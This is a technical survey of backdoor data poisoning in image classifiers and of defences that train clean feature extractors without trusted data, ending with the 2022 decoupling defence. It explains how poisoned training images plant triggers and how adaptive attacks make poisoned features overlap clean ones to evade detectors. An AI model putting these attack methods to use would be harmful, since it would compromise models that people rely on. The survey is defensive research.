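# Training a clean feature extractor on possibly poisoned data without trusted clean examples

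## Poisoned training data and the feature extractor

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns from tampered training data and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works as expected on every other input, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant one without access to the model by altering some of the examples it will be trained on (data poisoning). This is a practical worry because large training sets come from many sources and nobody checks every item. Since 2018, researchers have looked for ways to train safely on possibly poisoned data when no part of it is known to be clean. Much of that work concerns the layers of a network that turn an input into features, because much of the backdoor ends up there.

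CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ship, frog and cat, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) poisoned 2,500 of the training images (5%) by stamping a 2-by-2-pixel square on each and changing its label to a single target class, which is "cat" in the usual CIFAR-10 numbering. They then trained ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on the whole set in the normal way. The network classified 94.92% of the untouched test images correctly. When they stamped the square on test images from the other nine classes, it classified all of them as cats.

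The share of altered training examples, here 5%, is the poisoning rate. Two further numbers describe the outcome. Write $C(x)$ for the class that the model assigns to image $x$, $y$ for the true class, $G(x)$ for the image with the trigger added, and $t$ for the target class. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[C(x)=y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[C(G(x))=t \mid y\neq t].$$

The condition $y \neq t$ excludes real cats, for which "cat" is the right answer with or without a square. A defender wants the first number high and the second low, but even a model with no backdoor will not score exactly zero on the second. If it misclassifies 5% of images and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will label about 0.6% of the non-cats as cats.

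A backdoor attack can succeed with far less than 5% of the data poisoned. In a face-recognition experiment with some 600,000 training images, Chen, Liu and colleagues achieved an attack success rate above 90% with only about 50 poisoned images (*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, 2017). *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang, Karami and colleagues, 2022) notes that 50 images can also be enough on CIFAR-10. A filter that catches 97% of 2,500 poisoned images would leave 75, which could still be enough for an attack.

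### The attacks and the threat model

Huang and colleagues took their stamped square from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which put a fixed patch on some images and gave those images the attacker's label. The blended attack of Chen, Liu and colleagues faintly mixes a second picture into the image, for instance nine parts photograph to one part cartoon. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) instead bends the image slightly, always with the same smooth warp. Human inspectors misjudged 28% of the images in a test of this trigger, against 8% or less for four older ones.

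In their usual form, all of these are dirty-label attacks, which label the altered images as the target class whatever they show. A person checking the images labelled "cat" might therefore notice a frog. To avoid this, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) introduced a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned image keeps its correct label. Stamping the trigger on real cats does not work by itself, because the network can classify the images without relying on the trigger. Even at 25% poisoning, only one choice of target class gave an attack success rate above 50%. Turner and colleagues therefore first made the images harder to recognise, either by using an image generator to shift them towards another class or by making small pixel changes computed to mislead a separate classifier. The trigger then became the easier cue to learn. With this method, Huang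 and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class, 2.5% of the training set, and reached an attack success rate of 99%.

The threat model, in the form Huang and colleagues give it, divides control in a simple way. The attacker may change images and labels at will but has no hand in the network's architecture, the loss function or the training schedule. The defender runs the training and may reorganise it completely, but does not know what the trigger looks like, which class is the target, or how many examples are bad. (The defender does not know whether there is an attack at all, so a defence must also leave a clean training set usable.)

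Nguyen and Tran designed WaNet for a different setting, in which the attacker controls all of training and hands over a finished model. Huang and colleagues observed that the WaNet code changed only the training data, and rebuilt it as a pure poisoning attack. WaNet adds a second group of training images, with randomly disturbed warps and correct labels, so that the network learns only the one chosen warp. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, this addition cut the attack success rate from 96.22% to 31.72%, so Huang and colleagues left it out for that dataset. They also had to make the warp much stronger. A claim that a defence stops WaNet therefore applies to the particular version tested.

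Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. Chen, Liu and colleagues assumed the attacker knows neither the victim's model nor its data, whereas Turner and colleagues let the attacker know the architecture and training procedure. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and can design the attack to evade it. Success against the four standard attacks is weak evidence that a defence would withstand an adaptive one.

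### Why a new classifier head is not enough

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, also called the backbone or encoder, turns the image into a list of numbers, its features; in ResNet-18 there are 512 of them. The classifier head, often a single layer, turns the features into a score for each class:

$$\text{score}_c(x) = w_c \cdot \phi(x),$$

where $\phi$ is the extractor and $w_c$ holds the head's weights for class $c$. Nearly all of the network's millions of weights belong to $\phi$. Ordinary supervised training adjusts both parts together to fit the labels, so a false label shapes the features as well as the final decision.

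Wang and colleagues illustrate the pull of false labels with a simplified model that scores the raw image directly, as $w_c \cdot x$. Suppose a frog $x$ becomes a poisoned "cat" when the attacker adds the pattern $\Delta$, and suppose training makes the model right about its examples by a margin of at least $m$. For the poisoned image this means

$$(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{frog}})\cdot(x+\Delta) \ge m.$$

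If the model also recognises the original frog by the same margin, then $(w_{\text{frog}} - w_{\text{cat}})\cdot x \ge m$. Adding the two lines gives

$$(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{frog}})\cdot\Delta \ge 2m.$$

The small pattern alone has to favour "cat" by at least $2m$, because it must first cancel the evidence of the frog and then win by the margin. Both results are lower bounds, so they do not prove that the trigger's pull exceeds the frog's, and Wang and colleagues claim only that the algebra loosely suggests it. They report the same effect in experiments with deep networks. For a defence, it matters that the pressure comes from the label "cat" on a picture of a frog.

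A backdoor in the extractor can survive when a defender fits a new head on clean examples. Gu and colleagues trained a network on poisoned US traffic signs, then kept its convolutional layers (the extractor) and retrained all three layers above them from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. The accuracy of a control network, whose extractor was trained on clean US signs, fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. Neurons that had responded only to the trigger in the US network still responded to it in the Swedish one.

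*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) tested the repair without changing the task, which was CIFAR-10, using clean examples amounting to 2% of the training set. At poisoning rates of 10% and above, refitting the head brought the attack success rate of BadNets below 5%. At 5% and below it failed, and at 1% and 0.5% the attack success rate stayed at 100%. When Min and colleagues plotted the features for a blended attack, the triggered images formed a separate group at 10% poisoning but were mixed in with real members of the target class at 1%. A head that receives only features cannot separate the two kinds of image when they are mixed like this. Clean data also does not train it to separate them, since no clean image contains the trigger.

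The averages below cover four attacks at rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| What Min and colleagues retrained on clean data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| Head only | 94.35% | 90.91% |
| Whole network | 92.61% | 74.36% |
| Whole network, starting from a random head | 93.64% | 52.60% |
| Extractor only, under a fixed random head | 91.81% | 15.11% |

Given clean examples, a poisoned extractor can be repaired by changing its features. Min and colleagues then retrained the whole network, penalizing the head for resembling the old one. Across a wider set of attacks, this left an average attack success rate of 0.52% with 93.07% clean accuracy.

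Huang and colleagues report the converse. BadNets had an attack success rate of 5.20% when they trained the head on all the poisoned labels but kept it on top of a frozen extractor trained without labels. The rate was 100% when they instead used an extractor from supervised training in their full defence.

### What "no trusted clean data" can mean

"Without trusted clean examples" usually means that the defender has no verified labelled examples. Many defences start from a set of them. Huang and colleagues gave two rival methods a random 5% of the unpoisoned training data, and Wang and colleagues remark that most defences applied after training need a clean set and are sensitive to its size. Even a modest set helps. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted. The worst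 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Some later methods need only a handful of verified seed examples. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) is a training framework designed to need no additional clean set and no knowledge of the poisoning rate.

A defender without verified labels might still have verified inputs, meaning unlabelled images that no attacker has touched. Deleting the labels from poisoned data does not make its images clean. In the worked case, it removes 2,500 false labels but leaves the 2,500 squares in the images. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) assumes a defender who has no clean samples and whose additional unlabelled data may be clean or heavily poisoned. An attacker can plant a backdoor through unlabelled images alone, which is the problem that *Erasing Self-Supervised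 Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) addresses.

A defender can also download an extractor that someone else trained, trust it, and use it to judge the suspect data without any clean examples. This approach still relies on clean data, but in the extractor's training set, which the defender has never seen. The Swedish traffic sign example shows what happens if that set was poisoned.

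The defence of Huang and colleagues uses neither verified labels nor an outside model, but it learns its features from images that the attacker may have altered. Whether this is safe depends on how a network learns from images without labels.

### Learning features without labels

Self-supervised learning takes its training signal from the inputs themselves. The most relevant variety here is contrastive learning, and its standard example is SimCLR, from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020). SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping and resizing, random colour changes, and blur. The $2N$ copies pass through the feature extractor and then through a small additional network, the projection head, which outputs a vector $z$ for each copy. The two networks are trained together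 to give similar vectors to copies of the same image and dissimilar vectors to copies of different images. After training, the user discards the projection head and keeps the extractor.

For a copy $i$ whose partner is copy $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}.$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for vectors in opposite directions to 1 for vectors in the same direction. The sum is over all the other $2N-1$ copies, including the partner. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction is in effect the probability of picking the right partner out of the batch, and the batch loss is the average of the losses for all copies.

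Take two images, a frog and a truck, with two copies each, vectors of only two numbers, and $\tau = 0.5$.

| Copy | Vector | Similarity to partner | Similarity to the other image's copies | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 and −0.6 | 0.233 |
| Frog 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 and 0 | 0.627 |
| Truck 1 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 and 0.6 | 0.627 |
| Truck 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | −0.6 and 0 | 0.233 |

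For the first frog copy, the partner contributes $\exp(0.8/0.5) = 4.95$ and the two truck copies contribute 1 and 0.30. The partner's fraction of the total is 4.95/6.25, or 0.79, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that, 0.233. The second frog copy is just as similar to its partner but lies too near one of the truck copies, so its loss is higher, and the next training step will tend to push it and that truck copy apart. The average loss is 0.430. It would be 1.10 if all four vectors were equally similar, and 0.036 if each pair coincided and the two pairs pointed in opposite directions.

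The formula contains no labels. Even two different frogs in one batch count as a mismatch, but the features are still useful. A linear head on top of frozen SimCLR features reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a standard supervised network. In the worked case, the label "cat" has no effect on the poisoned frog's features. The poisoned frog differs from a clean frog by four pixels, so Wang and colleagues expect its features to lie near those of other frogs.

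The protection depends heavily on the alterations. Chen and colleagues found that crops of one photograph tend to share a distribution of colours, so a network trained with cropping alone could match the copies by colour and learn little about the objects. Changing the colours prevents this. A trigger that survives in both copies could let the network match them in a similar way. Huang and colleagues argue that strong alterations damage the trigger, which seems right for a tiny square that a crop may cut off but is less obvious for a pattern spread over the whole image. Turner and colleagues had already repeated their trigger in all four corners so that cropping and flipping would not remove it.

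### Semi-supervised learning and pseudo-labels

Ignoring the labels altogether is wasteful, since in the worked case 95% of them are untouched. It also costs accuracy. The frozen label-free extractor that held BadNets to 5.20% reached a clean accuracy of 82.25%, more than twelve points below ordinary training. Semi-supervised learning offers a way to use some of the labels and still learn from every image. Its original purpose had nothing to do with security: labels are expensive and images are cheap, so one trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The general form of the loss is

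$$L = L_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda L_{\text{unlabelled}},$$

where the first term measures the fit to the given labels and $\lambda$ weights the second.

The model's own predictions supply the target for the second term. In a common scheme, the model predicts the class of an unlabelled image, and if its confidence is high enough, say above 95%, training uses the prediction as the image's label, called a pseudo-label, either permanently or until the next prediction replaces it. Many methods also train for consistency by using the prediction for a lightly altered copy of an image as the target for a heavily altered copy.

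A defence can adapt this by splitting the training set into a clean pool, whose labels it keeps for now, and a suspect pool, whose images it uses without their labels. If the defence puts the poisoned frog in the suspect pool, it ignores the label "cat", and a model with sound features will give the image the pseudo-label "frog". The model then trains on an image that has the trigger and a correct label, which works against the backdoor.

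If enough poisoned frogs slip into the clean pool, the model learns from them that the square means "cat". It may then label the triggered images in the suspect pool "cat" too, restoring the attacker's labels. Clean-label poison is a different problem because the poisoned cats really are cats, so removing their labels and predicting new ones may only produce the same labels again.

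## Looking for poison in features learned from poisoned labels, 2018 to 2021

The first defences that needed no verified clean examples left supervised training unchanged. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, lets it learn the backdoor, and then searches its features for the poison. If the search finds suspicious images, the defender deletes them and trains a second network on the rest.

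### Outliers and clusters within a class

Dirty-label poisoning turns the target class into a mixture. In the worked case, the images labelled "cat" consist of 5,000 real cats and 2,500 pictures of other things with a square stamped on them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, showed that such a mixture leaves a trace in the network's features. Their method takes the features $\phi(x_i)$ of all images with one label, subtracts the mean $\hat\mu$, and finds the direction $v$ along which the features vary most (the top singular vector of the centred features). Each image then gets an outlier score,

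$$\tau_i = \big((\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender deletes the highest-scoring images, does the same for every other label, and retrains from scratch.

The direction $v$ tends to point toward the poison because the poison adds variance. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and the mean features of the clean and poisoned images are a distance $d$ apart, the variance along the line between the means grows by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$. Suppose each group has variance 1 in every direction, 5% of the class is poisoned, and $d = 10$. The variance along the line is then 1 + 0.0475 × 100 = 5.75, compared with 1 in every perpendicular direction. The class mean is 0.5 from the clean mean, so an image at the clean mean scores 0.5² = 0.25, while one at the poisoned mean scores 9.5² = 90.25.

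Tran and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition. If neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, some threshold on the score leaves less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group on the wrong side whenever

$$d^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the worked case, where a third of the class is poisoned, the guarantee requires a distance of 4.2 standard deviations. With only 150 poisoned images among 5,000 real cats, the required distance rises to 14 standard deviations.

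In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, each marked with a coloured pixel or a small X or L. Adding poisoned car images to the cat class raised the class's largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, but its second largest only from 892 to 1,031. In one attack on the cat class that used 250 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 83.3% of the time. One round of deletion left 24 of those images, and the success rate on the retrained network was 0.2%, close to the 0.1% for a network trained on clean data.

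The defender must supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, and the method deletes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a bound of 250, it deletes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these are clean if the attacker has poisoned only one class. Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where attacks reached a 100% success rate with 1% of the data poisoned.

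*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same kind of features. The method takes the last hidden layer's outputs for one class, reduces them to ten numbers per image, and splits the images into two groups with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearer of two centres. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy at 10% poison.

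However, k-means returns two groups for a clean class too, so the defender needs a further test to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues offer three:

- Compare the sizes. Clean classes tend to split roughly in half, while poisoned ones split in proportion to the poison.
- Compute the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the other. A score above a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 suggests poison.
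- Retrain the network without the suspect group and let it classify the images left out. Clean images mostly get their given label back, and poisoned ones mostly get the class they came from.

The first two tests can fail. One class of traffic signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71 and had a silhouette score of 0.09, while a clean class of digits split 30 to 70 with the same score. Retraining distinguished the two classes, because the new network assigned 99% of the excluded signs to the classes they came from and 86% of the excluded digits to their own label. The first two tests also require the poison to make up less than half of the class. A dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 reaches half when it relabels 5,000 images from other classes, a 10% poisoning rate that is common in experiments.

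Wang and colleagues also list the target class as information both detectors need. As published, both methods go through every class, so a defender who does not know the target can still run them, but risks deleting clean images from the other classes.

Some attacks barely separate poisoned features from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on a clean-label attack that leaves no visible trigger in the training images. The detector was told which class was poisoned and allowed to flag 135 of its 800 images, yet for most pairs of classes it found none of the 100 poisoned images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that even a single-pixel trigger can leave the two groups of CIFAR-10 features poorly separated. The silhouette test can also raise false alarms. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in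 Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studied patterns that mislead a network although nobody planted them, and found that many sets of clean images scored higher on the test than sets containing such patterns.

### Why the trigger stands out

Tran and colleagues attribute the signature to the labels. The trigger alone is enough to predict the target class, so training favours features that amplify it. The linear model of Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how strong this effect must be. In that model, the trigger's pull is at least twice the margin $m$.

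Let $m = 1$, and suppose the model scores a frog at 5 for "frog" and 2 for "cat". Once the attacker adds the trigger and the label "cat", the cat score must lead by at least 1. The trigger therefore has to shift the difference between the scores by at least 4, which is 3 to cancel the frog's lead plus 1 for the margin. The general bound, which is 2 here, applies to a frog that the model barely classifies correctly, with a lead of 1.

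Keeping the frog's actual lead in the inequality gives a firmer result than comparing the two lower bounds:

$$(w_{\text{cat}}-w_{\text{frog}})\cdot\Delta \;\ge\; (w_{\text{frog}}-w_{\text{cat}})\cdot x + m.$$

In a linear model that fits its poisoned examples, the trigger outweighs the frog by at least $m$. If the attacker adds the same trigger to many frogs, it must outweigh even the most frog-like of them by that margin. For frogs with leads of 1, 3 and 6, and $m = 1$, the trigger has to contribute at least 7. It then shifts all three images by the same large amount in the same direction, while images of real cats are not shifted.

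The argument is only suggestive for deep networks. Because the image passes through many nonlinear layers, a square's effect on the score depends on the picture around it, so $\Delta$ has no separate score to put in the inequality. The bound of $2m$ also assumes that the network would recognise the original frog, which the poisoned training set no longer contains. As evidence for deep networks, Wang and colleagues give a saliency map of a single test image, which highlights only the trigger.

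### Poison that the network learns first

A cue this strong should also be quick to learn. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss, which measures how badly the network fits an example's label. For six of the attacks, the average loss of the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training set), while the loss of clean images fell much more slowly.

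Their defence first widens this gap. For 20 epochs it replaces the loss $\ell$ of each example with

$$\text{sign}(\ell-0.5)\cdot\ell.$$

Training lowers an example's loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but below 0.5 the sign flips and training raises it. This keeps clean images from reaching a low loss, but the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that it gets low anyway. The defender then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, 500 on CIFAR-10, and trains on the whole set for another 60 epochs to recover accuracy. The last 20 epochs minimise the average loss on the other images minus the average loss on the isolated ones, so the network unlearns the isolated labels.

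The 500 isolated images include at most a tenth of the 5,000 poisoned ones. Under BadNets, a network retrained without them still had an attack success rate of 100%, but unlearning them reduced the rate to 3.04%. Li and colleagues attribute this to all the poisoned images sharing the same link between the trigger and one class, which a few examples are enough to break. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.73% to 7.69%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. The defence was weaker against the blended attack (16.23%) and against a trigger that varies from image to image (18.46%).

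Easy clean images can also have a low loss, so the defence may isolate them by mistake. In a BadNets test on CIFAR-10, only 26% of the 500 isolated images were poisoned without the trap, compared with all of them with it. Waiting longer does not help, because many clean images also reach a low loss after about 20 epochs of ordinary training. The number of isolated images is also fixed, so if the attacker has altered only 150 images, at least 350 of the 500 isolated ones must be clean. If the training set is clean, all 500 are. The network then unlearns correct labels, although the damage can be small. On clean CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 89.12% to 88.41%.

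Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, object that the isolated pool never changes once the defender has chosen it, and that under WaNet the loss does not fully separate poisoned from clean images. They also found the method so sensitive to its settings that they searched a grid of values and reported its best results. A real defender could not tune it that way, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might keep the loss of poisoned images high, but knew of no way to do so without interfering in training. Some later defences nevertheless deliberately train a model to learn the backdoor to expose the poison.

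### Attacks that make the features overlap

In 2018, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" for an attacker who controls only the data. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues found a way for such an attacker to do so. They use "latent separability" to mean the assumption that poisoned and clean images of the target class form separate clusters in the features.

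Their attacker puts the trigger on images from all classes but relabels only some of them. The rest keep their correct labels, which counteracts the strong trigger signal. In the linear model, fitting a stamped frog with a lead of 3 and the label "cat" requires a pull of at least 4 from the trigger, but fitting another with the same lead and the label "frog" requires a pull of at most 2, so no single trigger weight fits both. A deep network can still fit both images by combining the trigger with other details of each picture, which makes the features of poisoned images depend less on the trigger alone.

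The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. Qi and colleagues compensate by training on weak, varied versions of the trigger and using a stronger one at test time. Their Adaptive-Blend attack cuts the trigger picture into 16 pieces and mixes a random half of them into each training image at 15% opacity. At test time it uses the whole picture at 20% opacity. Adaptive-Patch puts one of four faint patches on each training image and two fully opaque ones on each test image.

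In the CIFAR-10 tests below, every attack used 150 mislabelled images, 0.3% of the training set. Adaptive-Blend added 150 correctly labelled images with the trigger, and Adaptive-Patch added 300. SCAn and SPECTRE are detectors from 2021 that also look for separate groups in the features. Each cell gives the share of mislabelled poison the detector removed, followed by the attack success rate after retraining.

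| Detector | BadNets | Blended | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | –, 99.9% | –, 89.0% | –, 76.5% | –, 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0%, 1.3% | 53.8%, 58.6% | 13.3%, 62.0% | 10.0%, 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 100.0%, 1.1% | 0.0%, 87.8% | 0.0%, 76.0% | 0.0%, 97.5% |
| SCAn | 99.1%, 1.0% | 0.0%, 87.8% | 0.0%, 78.2% | 0.0%, 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 100.0%, 0.8% | 96.4%, 5.7% | 6.9%, 69.0% | 0.0%, 94.8% |

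At this low rate, even the ordinary blended attack from 2017 got past three of the four detectors. SPECTRE's failure against the adaptive attacks is the most informative, because it removed at least 96% of the poison in all six older attacks that Qi and colleagues tried. The small amount of poison does not explain the failure, since SPECTRE still removed 84% when the ordinary blended attack used only 50 images. The correctly labelled images explain much of the difference. Without them, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poison, and the attack success rate after retraining was 9.1%.

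The attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images, because the network then learns a strong trigger signal despite the correct labels. Even with 150, some separation remains between poisoned and clean features. When Qi and colleagues used information about which images were poisoned to fit the best linear boundary between the two groups, the groups lay much closer together than in the older attacks but still differed. A better detector might therefore find the poison, but it would have to work without that information.

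*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) accepts the result and argues more broadly that detecting poison is ill-defined without assumptions about the data or the attack. Every defence therefore relies on some assumption, such as latent separability, which an attacker who knows the defence can violate.

The detectors need the trained features. Tran and colleagues found the signal too weak to detect in raw pixels, and clustering the raw MNIST images at 10% poison gave an accuracy of only 58.6%. The poison becomes detectable because the network has learned the trigger from labels the attacker wrote. The attacker can therefore change the features the defender inspects by writing different labels.

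## Pretraining without labels, the decoupling defence of 2022

The decoupling-based backdoor defence (DBD), which Huang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2022, first trains the feature extractor on the images alone, so that the attacker's labels cannot influence it at this stage. The defender then uses the labels to train a head and to identify which labels are believable. Finally, the defender trains the whole network using only the believable labels.

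Huang and colleagues arrived at this design by comparing the features learned with and without labels. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with BadNets and with the label-consistent attack, and trained networks on each poisoned set with ordinary supervised training and with SimCLR. They plotted the features using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. After supervised training, the poisoned images formed their own cluster under both attacks, whereas after SimCLR they lay among images of the classes they actually show. Frogs stamped with the trigger, for example, lay among the other frogs.

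### Training a head on labels that may be false

In the first stage, the defender deletes all the labels and runs SimCLR on the 50,000 images. Huang and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs for their plots but only 100 for the defence itself, where keeping the backdoor out of the extractor matters more than getting the best possible extractor.

In the second stage, the defender freezes the extractor and trains the head for ten epochs on all the given labels, including the false ones. The head receives only the extractor's features. In the worked case, about 280 of the 5,000 frogs carry the square and the label "cat". If their features are nearly the same as those of the other 4,720 frogs, the head cannot fit both labels and learns the majority label, "frog". The stamped frogs then have a high loss, which exposes their labels as false.

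The defender now faces an older problem, learning from noisy labels. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the image's given label $y$. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that networks trained with it overfit wrong labels in easy classes and learn too little in hard ones. They added a second term in which the prediction and the label change places:

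$$L_{\text{SCE}} = \alpha\Big(-\sum_k q_k\log p_k\Big)+\beta\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log q_k\Big).$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $q_k$ is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (2024) explains that the reverse term tolerates some noise but training with it alone is too slow, which is why the loss combines the two terms. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$.

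The logarithm of zero is infinite, so a program has to replace the zeros in $q$ with some small number. If that number is 0.0001, whose logarithm is −9.21, the loss reduces to

$$-0.1\log p_y + 9.21\,(1-p_y).$$

The table compares the two losses for three images. The "pull" is the slope of the loss with respect to the given label's score, or how hard a training step pushes that score up.

| Probability of the given label | Cross-entropy | Symmetric loss | Pull of cross-entropy | Pull of symmetric loss |
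|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (easy clean image) | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 (hard clean image) | 0.69 | 4.67 | 0.50 | 2.35 |
| 0.02 (poisoned image) | 3.91 | 9.42 | 0.98 | 0.28 |

Cross-entropy produces its largest gradient on the poisoned image, so the head gradually fits the false labels and their loss falls. The symmetric loss produces a gradient about eight times larger on the image with an uncertain prediction than on the poisoned one, and the head mostly doesn't fit the false labels.

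The symmetric loss has to gain its advantage over cross-entropy during training, because for a finished head both losses fall steadily as $p_y$ rises, so they rank the images in the same order and would select the same ones. Huang and colleagues plotted both losses for BadNets at 20% poisoning, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and found a much wider gap between poisoned and clean images with the symmetric loss. Some of that difference may come from the rescaling, because cross-entropy has no upper bound and a few very badly fitted images can push the rescaled values of all the others toward zero. The choice of loss doesn't seem critical, since the full defence kept the attack success rate between 0.14% and 1.51% across four attacks when two other noise-tolerant losses were used instead.

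After the ten epochs, the defender ranks all the images by loss. The 25,000 with the lowest loss form the clean pool and keep their labels. The defender removes the labels from the other 25,000, which form the suspect pool. In the worked case 47,500 labels are correct, so the defender deliberately discards at least 22,500 correct labels to avoid the 2,500 incorrect ones.

### Fine-tuning with MixMatch

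The third stage trains the whole network on both pools with *MixMatch* (2019), a semi-supervised method. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) classes it as "holistic" because it combines several older techniques. At each training step, MixMatch takes a batch of labelled images and an equally large batch of unlabelled ones, and processes them as follows.

1. It makes one randomly altered copy of each labelled image and several, usually two, of each unlabelled image.
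2. It averages the model's predictions for the copies of an unlabelled image. If the model assigns frog, cat and ship the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for one copy and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the other, the average is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
3. It sharpens the average by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to 1. With $T = 0.5$, the setting in DBD, this means squaring, and the example becomes 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The result is the pseudo-label, which still spreads some probability over the less likely classes.
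4. It blends each image with another one drawn at random from the two batches, and blends their labels in the same proportion (a technique called MixUp). Four parts stamped frog and one part truck get a label that is four parts the frog's pseudo-label and one part "truck".

Write $X'$ and $U'$ for the processed labelled and unlabelled batches, $K$ for the number of classes, $p_x$ and $p_u$ for the model's predictions, and $q$ and $\bar q$ for the blended labels and pseudo-labels. The loss is

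$$L=\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{(x,q)\in X'}H(q,p_x)+\frac{\lambda_u}{K\,|U'|}\sum_{(u,\bar q)\in U'}\lVert p_u-\bar q\rVert^2,$$

where $H$ is cross-entropy. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities can never exceed 2, so one wrong pseudo-label does limited damage, whereas cross-entropy can grow without limit. Huang and colleagues set $\lambda_u$ to 15 on CIFAR-10 and trained for 190 epochs. After every epoch they ranked all the images again and redrew the pools.

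The extractor is no longer frozen at this point, so false labels in the clean pool can affect the features again. The protection depends on how clean the first split is and whether later splits stay clean.

### Results in the original tests

Huang and colleagues tested the four standard attacks, poisoning 5% of the data in the dirty-label attacks and 2.5% in the label-consistent one. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

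| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, DBD | ImageNet subset, no defence | ImageNet subset, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.92%, 100% | 92.41%, 0.96% | 80.23%, 90.49% | 80.99%, 0.26% |
| Blended | 94.14%, 98.25% | 92.18%, 1.73% | 82.07%, 95.57% | 81.63%, 0.16% |
| WaNet | 94.29%, 98.64% | 91.20%, 0.39% | 80.98%, 96.22% | 82.05%, 0.33% |
| Label-consistent | 94.82%, 99.19% | 91.45%, 0.34% | – | – |

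Ordinary mistakes alone would produce an attack success rate near 1%. Neural Cleanse and Neural Attention Distillation, the two other methods that received 2,500 clean images, left WaNet's success rate on CIFAR-10 at 98.52% and 9.49%, respectively. DBD reduces accuracy by less than 2% under dirty-label attacks according to Huang and colleagues, but their own CIFAR-10 figures show losses between 2.0 and 3.1 points. Accuracy also falls when there is no attack. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Wang, Karami and colleagues measured 92.05% with DBD and 94.45% with their standard training.

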